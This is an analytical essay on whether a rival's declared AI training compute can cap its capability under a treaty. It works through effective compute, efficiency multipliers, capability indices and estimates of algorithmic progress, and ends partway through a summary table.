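# Can declared training compute put a ceiling on a rival's AI capability?

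## What a compute declaration says and what a ceiling requires

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Large models need so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros). The European Union already attaches legal duties to models above a certain total, and some proposed treaties would ban training runs above a set limit. Under such a treaty, a state or company would declare the compute used to train its models, and a rival or an inspector would try to estimate from the declaration how capable those models could be.

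A true declaration is enough for a reasonable guess at a rival's capability, but not for a ceiling, meaning a level that the capability does not exceed. Developers differ in how much capability they get from each operation, and the declared figure contains no information about that.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, its parameters, which the developer's software adjusts little by little as it works through training data. Most of the compute has usually gone into pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next fragment of text (a token) in an enormous collection of documents. The model's average error at this task is its pretraining loss. Post-training comes afterwards and consists chiefly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever worked. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities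 for pacing the frontier*, explains that models learn to solve science problems and write code in this later stage, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.)

Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations a second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week at full speed.

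Developers can count from the hardware or from the model, and the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives a formula for each. From the hardware,

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the fraction of that peak the run achieves. From the model, if it is a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind,

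C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. One of the Commission's worked cases has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The guidelines accept estimates within 30%. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would make developers report both counts, since a wide gap between them may point to a false declaration.

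The European Commission excludes from the count any compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for research into more efficient training techniques. This matters a great deal for ceilings, because a developer can run experiments for a year to find a better way to train, and its next declaration will be no larger and, if anything, smaller.

### Why treaty drafters want it anyway

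The appeal of limiting compute is mostly practical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote one draft treaty, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it would ideally limit capabilities themselves, but nobody can know those until training is over, when it may be too late. Developers can, however, work out beforehand roughly how many operations a big run will take, because such runs are expensive and planned in detail. Inspectors can also count the chips, since they are physical objects. Heim and Koessler point out that a firm that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer did without looking at the customer's model or data.

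Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how loss falls predictably as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, though that relationship is less regular. Heim and Koessler describe a chain from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk, with an imperfect correlation at every link. They recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

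However, a scaling law holds only for a fixed training method and fixed data quality. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises this as a difficulty for its own thresholds, because while algorithms and data are improving quickly, nobody can use the laws to forecast precisely what capabilities a given number of FLOP will produce across the whole field.

### Efficiency and effective compute

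*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets per FLOP, from hardware price-performance, which is FLOP per dollar. Cheaper chips let a rival buy more operations, which an honest declaration will include, but a better training method improves performance without adding to the declared total.

To put a number on efficiency one needs a yardstick. Call it the reference recipe: the best public training method and data on some fixed date. The efficiency multiplier, K, is the number of times more compute the reference recipe would need to match a given model. If a developer's run of 10^25 FLOP yields a model that the reference recipe could equal only with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, K is 4. A clumsy developer can have a K below 1. Multiplying the two gives effective compute,

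E = C × K,

which is the compute that would have produced an equally good model under the reference recipe. Researchers already use the same construction on a small scale. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a comparison of optimizers (the rules by which training software adjusts parameters), the multiplier comes from finding the budget at which a baseline optimizer reaches the loss that a new one reached with its own budget.

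K is not quite a fixed property of a developer, although the formula makes it look like one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that effective compute is a simple product only if efficiency gains are the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a large exception in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, on which today's language models are based, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a loss that was easy to reach and 29 times as much at a lower one. From the fitted curves, they estimated a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Most of the smaller improvements they tried gave about the same benefit at every size. The exception matters for a ceiling because someone who had tested the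 transformer only at small scale would have underestimated its K at full scale and set the ceiling too low. K therefore has to be the value at the declared compute.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. A treaty that sets its limit in effective compute must therefore name the reference recipe and its date, and define what counts as a match. Heim and Koessler found no agreement on that definition in 2024. If a match means equal pretraining loss, K leaves out everything that post-training adds. A treaty that forbids a capability needs a K based on what the finished model can do.

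### Why a ceiling needs a bound on K

A model's capability rises with its effective compute, E, but a declaration fixes only C. If the analyst also knows that K is at most M, then E is at most C × M. The ceiling on the rival's capability is then the capability of a model trained with the reference recipe on C × M FLOP.

Without M as an upper bound on K, declared compute puts no ceiling on capability. If the reference recipe would need compute X to reach a given level of capability, a developer whose K equals X / C can reach it with the declared compute C. So if K is unbounded, every declared C is compatible with every level of capability. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP matches what the reference recipe gets from 10^27 FLOP if K is 100, and from 10^30 FLOP if K is 100,000.

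A given capability presumably requires some minimum amount of computing, so K presumably has a bound, but the bound can't be used in a calculation until someone knows roughly where it lies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model needs, and it calls its own threshold a gamble on the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. Its draft agreement tries to supply the missing bound by law. It would restrict research on better algorithms, and inspectors would let monitored runs use only methods older than the agreement. If that worked, K would more or less stop growing. The ceiling would then depend on the rival also obeying the limits on algorithms, which are harder to monitor than chips.

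Heim and Koessler are more reassuring. They rate compute as difficult to circumvent, because a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. But this holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm, and so for a given K. They acknowledge this, and regard efficiency gains as gradual progress in the field, not as evasion. That seems reasonable for a regulator watching an industry, but the reason K rose doesn't matter to an analyst watching a rival.

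A recent disclosure gives some idea of how far outsiders can misjudge K. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report of the statement, reports that he also said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and many recent gains came from better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the total includes post-training and calls the news really bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute.

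Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thought that several of them probably used less than 10^26. Anyone could use those models and see their capability, so overestimating C threefold meant underestimating K threefold. Nesov also thought that the company's largest models might well have used more than 10^26. An error of a factor of three is much smaller than one of 100, but Anthropic was only keeping a commercial secret and had no inspector to deceive.

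### A rival declares 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a treaty adopts as its reference recipe the best public methods of its first day, and forbids any model as capable as that recipe would produce with 10^27 FLOP. This is the capability limit. One year later a rival declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the declaration is true. The rival has broken the treaty if E is 10^27 or more, which requires a K of 100 or more. (Runs that the rival never declares are a separate way for any ceiling to fail, and no estimate of K helps with them.)

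A run of this size is not unusual. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission uses in its examples, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would finish it in a little over three weeks. The same chips would need more than six years for 10^27. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once it passes 10^25, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably do so within months. Honest miscounting has only a modest effect on the K needed for a violation. If the rival's figure is off by up to the 30% that the Commission tolerates, that K is between 77 and 143.

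The analyst can most easily produce a central estimate, the capability that a developer of typical efficiency would get from 10^25 FLOP. Published rates of progress range from about threefold a year in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to about sixfold in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. After one year, these rates would put K between 3 and 6 and E between 3 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25, far below the limit. But this only approximates the rival's capability. If the estimate is a median, the rival is as likely to be above it as below, and the analyst cannot tell from the estimate alone how far above it the rival could be.

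A percentile bound adds a judgement about how much efficiency varies between developers. Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival's K exceeds 20. The 95th-percentile bound on E is then 2 × 10^26, and the analyst may claim that the model is no more capable than that, with one chance in twenty of being wrong. The 5% describes the analyst's own uncertainty, so it is only as good as the analyst's beliefs about that variation. It does mean that the chance of a violation is below 5%, but how far below depends on the extreme tail, where K reaches 100 and the analyst has the least evidence.

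An absolute maximum would be a K that no developer could exceed, whatever its talent or luck, and only this would justify an analyst in saying "cannot". Scaling laws don't provide such a maximum, because they describe how known methods behave. The analyst can therefore offer only a percentile bound with its assumptions stated, including the safety margin, M, which is a multiplier the analyst chose. For the same declared run, the analyst would clear the rival with M at 20 but not with M at 100.

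## Making the central estimate from declared compute

To make the central estimate, the analyst multiplies the declared compute by the K of a typical developer at that date, then uses a curve fitted to models made with the reference recipe to find the capability that matches the product. With a K of 3 after one year, the rival's E is 3 × 10^25, about 33-fold below the limit of 10^27. A K of 3 is a low choice, because *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain as high as 60-fold. Even a K of 60 would leave E at 6 × 10^26, still below the limit.

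Nobody observes K directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that researchers usually infer efficiency gains as a residual, the part of a rise in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity growth. Any error in the curve therefore ends up in K, so the estimate of K depends on which curve is used.

### From compute to a capability score

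The best-known curves predict pretraining loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use one with the common form

L = 1070 × E^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. On this curve the central estimate corresponds to a loss of 1.82 and the treaty's limit to a loss of 1.77. (The coefficients come from older training methods, so a real treaty would need a new fit for its own reference recipe.)

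A treaty inspector can learn very little about what a model can do from a loss of 1.77. Gundlach and his co-authors therefore fit a second, S-shaped curve from loss to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. As loss falls, scores barely move at first, climb quickly through a middle range, and then level off. Like any single exam, MMLU separates models only in its middle range, and AI developers soon build models that score above it.

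The research group Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Epoch AI and its co-authors at Google DeepMind model each result as

score = σ(s × (A − B)).

Here A is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how sharply scores respond to the difference between A and B, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted all these values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models link their tests. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't assume that compute and capability are related.

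Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The index has since grown to cover 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

A single number summarises capability better than one might expect. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with another built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Epoch AI found that single benchmarks track the index less evenly, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a low of 0.46. It also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score while being very capable in its own field. This matters for a treaty whose drafters fear one particular skill, since single tasks are harder to predict than general capability.

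### What an error in K is worth

Among models trained with the same recipe, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. For the reference recipe,

A = k × ln(E) + b.

The slope, k, determines how much an error in K matters. If the true K is r times the analyst's figure, the rival's capability is k × ln(r) higher than the central estimate, whatever the declared compute was.

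Epoch AI estimated the slope from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. A fit across all models with known compute gave a steeper slope of 0.22, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so that slope includes some of the gains from better methods. An analyst who used the steeper slope and also multiplied by K would count part of the progress twice. Twelve models from one company are weak evidence on which to base a treaty, and Epoch AI lacked the data to test its assumption of a straight line at different scales.

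At a slope of 0.168, a tenfold error in K is worth about 9 points on the public index, if one uses the two fixed models to convert between the scales. Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Those figures allow a rough translation:

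| True K, relative to the analyst's figure | Capability above the central estimate | Equivalent progress at the frontier | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 points | 4 months | 2 times |
| 10 times | 9 points | 8 months | 4 times |
| 33 times | 14 points | 12 months | 7 times |
| 100 times | 18 points | 16 months | 13 times |

In the running example, the limit is therefore about 14 points above the central estimate. With the lowest and highest of the three slopes, it would be 10 or 17 points above. Fourteen points is also the distance between Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released a year later, so the 33-fold gap amounts to about one year of recent progress.

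With a flatter slope, an error in K changes the capability estimate less. But analysts also use the slope to infer K from the scores of known models, and a flatter slope makes the same scores imply a wider range of K. If one model scores 0.3 units higher than another on the Rosetta Stone scale with the same compute, its inferred K is 4.5 times as high at a slope of 0.20 and 12 times as high at a slope of 0.12. A flatter slope also increases the effect of measurement error on K. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, and 3 points either way changes K by about a factor of two.

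### How far models stray from the curve

Training compute only loosely determines capability, even among leading developers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, about a month after xAI released Grok 4. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, yet it scored 0.14 units higher. At the average slope, GPT-5's K is therefore more than ten times Grok 4's.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how much compute efficiency varied across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a regression that separates the effects of compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and the developer another 14%. Nearly half of the variation was not explained by any of the three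 factors. Converted into the amount of compute that would change scores equally, this unexplained variation amounts to a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles. That figure excludes the average differences between developers, which were as large as 61-fold.

An analyst could turn this spread into a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next model's value, if it comes from the same population, with a stated probability. If K follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 3, with that 41-fold spread, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 51. The chance that K reaches 100 is then a little under 1%. This result depends heavily on the test: on a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold, which raises the chance to about 4%. Both percentages leave out the differences between developers.

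Some of this spread comes from how compute and capability were measured, not from efficiency. Mertens and his colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute for several closed models, and a model that its developer tuned for one exam will look efficient on that exam. The true spread in general capability could be narrower.

Even a perfectly measured spread would not give a ceiling, because the interval describes only developers like those in the sample. Most of the sampled models came from a public leaderboard of models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because they had no figures for the compute used in that process. Other datasets have similar gaps. Denain (2025) notes in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that Epoch AI's trends omit many of the top performers, such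 as OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates. According to a reply in the comments on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The curves therefore tend to omit models from developers that are both successful and secretive.

A secretive rival's models are among those missing from the sample. The rival may also have a motive that most developers in the sample lacked. No treaty counted their FLOP, and many of them wanted a model that was cheap to run or adapted someone else's. A rival that wants forbidden capability from a permitted run will put its best people to work on reaching the upper tail of K. But a secretive rival could equally be clumsy because it is cut off from everyone else's ideas, so the analyst has no clear reason to raise the central estimate. The "95%" in the interval, however,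 no longer describes the chance that the interval is right about this rival. Adding another thousand public models would make the estimate for a typical developer more precise, but it would not fix this problem.

One finding in the same study supports a ceiling less than it seems to. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and conclude that scale matters far more there than anyone's secret methods. But their comparison covers a period in which the compute behind the top model rose almost 5,000-fold, which makes a 40-fold difference in efficiency look minor. Once a rival's compute is declared, it no longer varies, and the remaining uncertainty is in K.

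### Do diminishing returns help?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. With the paper's default values, the gap in loss between their models widens for a little over three years and then shrinks, because both developers have reached the flat part of the curve relating loss to compute, where even a huge advantage in compute lowers loss only slightly.

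A hidden efficiency advantage acts like extra compute, so the argument should apply to K as well. On the paper's curve, a 100-fold increase in effective compute lowers loss by 0.30 starting from 10^21 FLOP, but by only 0.07 starting from 10^25. So perhaps the analyst needn't worry much about a rival whose K is 100.

But the treaty's limit lies on the same curve. As the curve flattens, the forbidden model moves closer to the permitted ones, and a rival with a K of 100 still reaches it. In the running example, only 0.05 of loss separates the central estimate from the limit. Either that difference is too small to matter, and the treaty forbids something hardly different from what it allows, or it does matter, and so does the error in K. By a formula in the paper, an ideal observer would need only about 50 tokens of text, on average, to tell whether the model at the central estimate or the one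 at the limit predicts better, with a 5% chance of error.

It is also doubtful that capability flattens the way loss does. On Epoch AI's scale, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Each further point takes more FLOP than the last, but K multiplies FLOP too, so a 33-fold error is worth 14 points at any scale. The exam scores in *Meek Models* do converge, partly because the fitted curve stops at 80%, above which the dataset had no models. In the paper's model of tasks that need several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. Its real-world data on models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, suggest that the gap is constant or growing, though the paper calls the data inconclusive. *Meek Models* also leaves open whether its argument holds for reinforcement learning, or for contests in which a small edge decides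 who wins.

The paper is more of a warning for a treaty, because it concludes that restricting total compute may not keep frontier capability from spreading. The meek developer's models keep improving on the same budget. The paper assumes that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, an ordinary developer with no secret methods would reach the treaty's limit with a 10^25 FLOP run in about four and a half years.

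## How fast training efficiency improves

That date depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, an ordinary developer would reach the limit with a 10^25 FLOP run after two years. At the 60-fold annual rate that *The Closing Window* cites, it would take less than fourteen months. The published estimates differ this much partly because the data are poor and partly because the estimates measure different things, only some of which are close to K.

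### Estimates from past models

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's loss on a standard collection of text such as Wikipedia articles. An ordinary scaling law relates the loss L to the number of parameters P and training tokens D:

L = u / P^α + v / D^β,

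where u, v, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. To represent better methods, they let each parameter and each token count for more every year. After t years, P parameters do the work of P × e^(gt), and D tokens do the work of D × e^(ht). Since compute is roughly 6 × P × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h even if the developer spends no more FLOP.

Ho and his co-authors tried about 90 versions of this model and chose among them by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. In the chosen version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). At that rate, K would grow 2.7-fold a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, but it cites a 2024 study that is almost certainly this one, so its range isn't independent support.

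Anson Ho later criticised the method in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The fit assumes that at any given date all developers had equally good methods. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit can't separate the effects of the two advantages. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and recalculating with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year.

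Mertens and colleagues separated the progress that all developers shared from the gains particular to each developer. Over the two and a half years of their sample, the shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, or about 2.3 times as much each year. On hard mathematics problems, the figure for the whole period was 11 times. These figures leave out each developer's own gains, so they are low estimates for a rival with good methods of its own.

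### Estimates from capability

Epoch AI used its Rosetta Stone scale to calculate a rate from capability instead of loss. The researchers used the LLaMA families to estimate the slope of capability against the natural log of training compute, which was 0.168. They then calculated how far each model's capability exceeded what its compute alone would predict. Among the most capable models at each date, this surplus grew by 0.297 units a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as many FLOP each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). Using the slope from a single family changes this multiple to 4, 5 or 20, depending on the family, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

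The most capable models aren't necessarily the most efficient, since a developer can also increase capability by spending more. Among the models with the largest surplus, estimated growth was about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This figure is more relevant to a ceiling because a rival trying to get around the treaty would aim to match those models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from the METR time horizon. Their formula is

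growth of ln K = (growth of ln H) / ε − growth of ln C,

where H is the time horizon and ε is the percentage by which H rises when compute rises by 1%. In round numbers, H doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold a year. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, ε was about 0.45, so a 3.3-fold rise in H takes about 14 times as much effective compute. Actual training compute has grown about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for efficiency. The 95% interval runs from 2 to 37. The upper end is so high because ε comes from only two families, and a slightly smaller ε makes the result much larger.

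In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the simplest method and got the highest rate. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the first model to reach the score and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. By the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. An average using weights he chose himself was 57-fold. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and his overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

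Such falls do happen. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute.

Still, the method might overstate progress for several reasons. Newer developers may have tuned their models for the benchmarks. Reasoning models earn part of their score by computing more when they answer, which training FLOP don't include. The method counts only record holders, so an underestimate of one model's compute can set the whole trend. A commenter on Scher's post called the method unreliable and expected it to exaggerate real progress, but still forecast that it would show a 13-fold fall over the following year.

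Scher distinguishes catching up from advancing the frontier. A developer that is catching up can train on the output of a larger model that already has the capability, which may save a great deal of compute. K includes that saving, so the catch-up rate is the right one if somebody has already built a model at the treaty's limit and the rival can use it. If nobody has built one, the lower frontier rates are a better guide.

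### Rebuilding the gains by experiment

Ho's own best guess is that efficiency rises tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. But he finds it odd that, at this rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ about a millionfold in efficiency when their designs are fairly similar. Experiments that retrain models with old and new methods to find the source of the gains have produced much lower estimates.

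Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its features one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate factors, including the one for the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7, but when the researchers tested all the changes at once, the factor was only 7.9. An analyst therefore can't estimate a rival's K by multiplying the improvements reported in published papers, because many of them overlap.

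The rate that Ho and his co-authors found in 2024 compounds to a gain in training efficiency of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and his co-authors could account for 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. (An earlier version of their paper had 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.) They attribute 352-fold to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold to a better balance between parameters and training data, and about 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. These figures are for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17, so the 352-fold figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also ran no experiments on training data quality.

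*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the gains from better data and better models separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave the same improvement as 12.0 times as much compute, and better models the same as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

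The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later teams started with scrapes of the whole internet, and some trained a separate program to pick out the text that would help a model most. If these results held at larger scales, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms but not improvements to data would miss the bigger source of progress.

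These results may not hold for large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model benefits a lot from carefully selected text because it has little capacity. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to repeat the same material dozens of times, which makes it worse. They also think their figure understates the value of work on models, since much of that work went into making very large training runs possible.

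The longest detailed history of progress comes from a contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 that cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or 6.5-fold a year.

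Much of the gain came from catching up with existing methods. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to ideas that entrants took straight from papers and software libraries, 3.0-fold to ideas they adapted, and only 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the contest. Because the starting point was close to a 2019 design, Hans Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* and arrives at 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold with better data. Both the 6.5 figure and the 1.6-fold annual rate correctly describe the same contest. The lower figure is more relevant to a treaty whose reference recipe is the best public method on the treaty's first day, because that recipe would already include everything the entrants borrowed.

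### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The experiments also used runs at least a million times smaller than the rival's declared run, and other gains may grow with size as the transformer's did. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose this design multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who tested it only at the smaller size would estimate the rival's effective compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

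Small-scale results can also overstate the gains at larger scales. Some speedrun tricks are settings that suit one particular model size, and the contest's founder doesn't expect all of them to work on larger models. Because the error can go either way, an analyst can't apply a standard correction to small-scale results. Someone has to either test the method at or near 10^25 FLOP, which is expensive, or accept a wide range for K.

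The historical rates may also partly reflect larger training runs, not just new discoveries. Developers were scaling up their runs while researchers were finding better methods, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how a researcher who uses the old design as the baseline throughout can mistake the growing benefit of one invention for a series of new ones.

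Davidson's second invented case shows how large the difference might be over one year. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company had instead used its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, its 2025 methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. With the 2025 methods as the reference recipe, K is 3.3 for the larger run and 2.5 for the smaller one.

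If the historical growth in K owes much to growing compute, K would therefore grow more slowly under a treaty that holds training runs at 10^25 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress for this reason. But relying on that slowdown would be unwise. Epoch AI's review notes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

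### Prices fall faster than training compute

Scher's post quotes an OpenAI estimate that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model, and it falls for several reasons unrelated to training efficiency, such as cheaper chips and competition between sellers. An analyst who mistook the estimate for the growth of K would conclude that an ordinary developer could break the treaty in about fifteen months.

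Developers can even lower the price of running a model by using more training compute, which raises the declared FLOP. A small model trained for much longer than usual can match a bigger one and costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

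The raw price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For open models on one set of hard science questions, the price has fallen 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares a price-based figure of about 3-fold a year with the 8-month halving time for pretraining (about 2.8-fold a year) and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are close, but the first is about running models and the second covers only pretraining, so their agreement is only weak evidence for any of them.

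### What the rates imply for K

Most of these estimates use data that end in 2025 or earlier, and progress may have sped up since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Those figures reflect both better methods and larger runs, so they don't give a rate for K. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the acceleration to two years of accumulated research reaching a product all at once, just as OpenAI began to scale up its pretraining again. If so, a steady yearly rate poorly describes one developer's K, which can stay nearly flat for two years and then jump.

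The table nevertheless assumes steady rates, with K at 1 on the treaty's first day. Brackets give the researchers' own ranges where available. The three-year figures are the yearly ones cubed, so any error in the rate grows quickly. After one year, no central estimate reaches 100, the K that a violation requires. After three years, the central estimates from the Rosetta Stone scale, Scher's record holders and Ho's best guess all exceed 100, while the experimental estimates remain far below it. Even at the 2.7-fold rate from 2024, a safety margin of 20 that looked cautious on the first day would be about equal to a typical developer's K after three years. None of the rates includes a lead that a rival has kept secret.

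| Source | What it measures | K after one year | K after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | One small training task, 2019–2026 | 1.6 (2.2 with better data) | 4 (11 with better data) |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, from experiments extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 9 |
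| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores, progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 2.3 | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of past models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 20 (6 to 260) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of task a model can complete | 3.5 (2 to 37) | 44 (7 to 51,000) |
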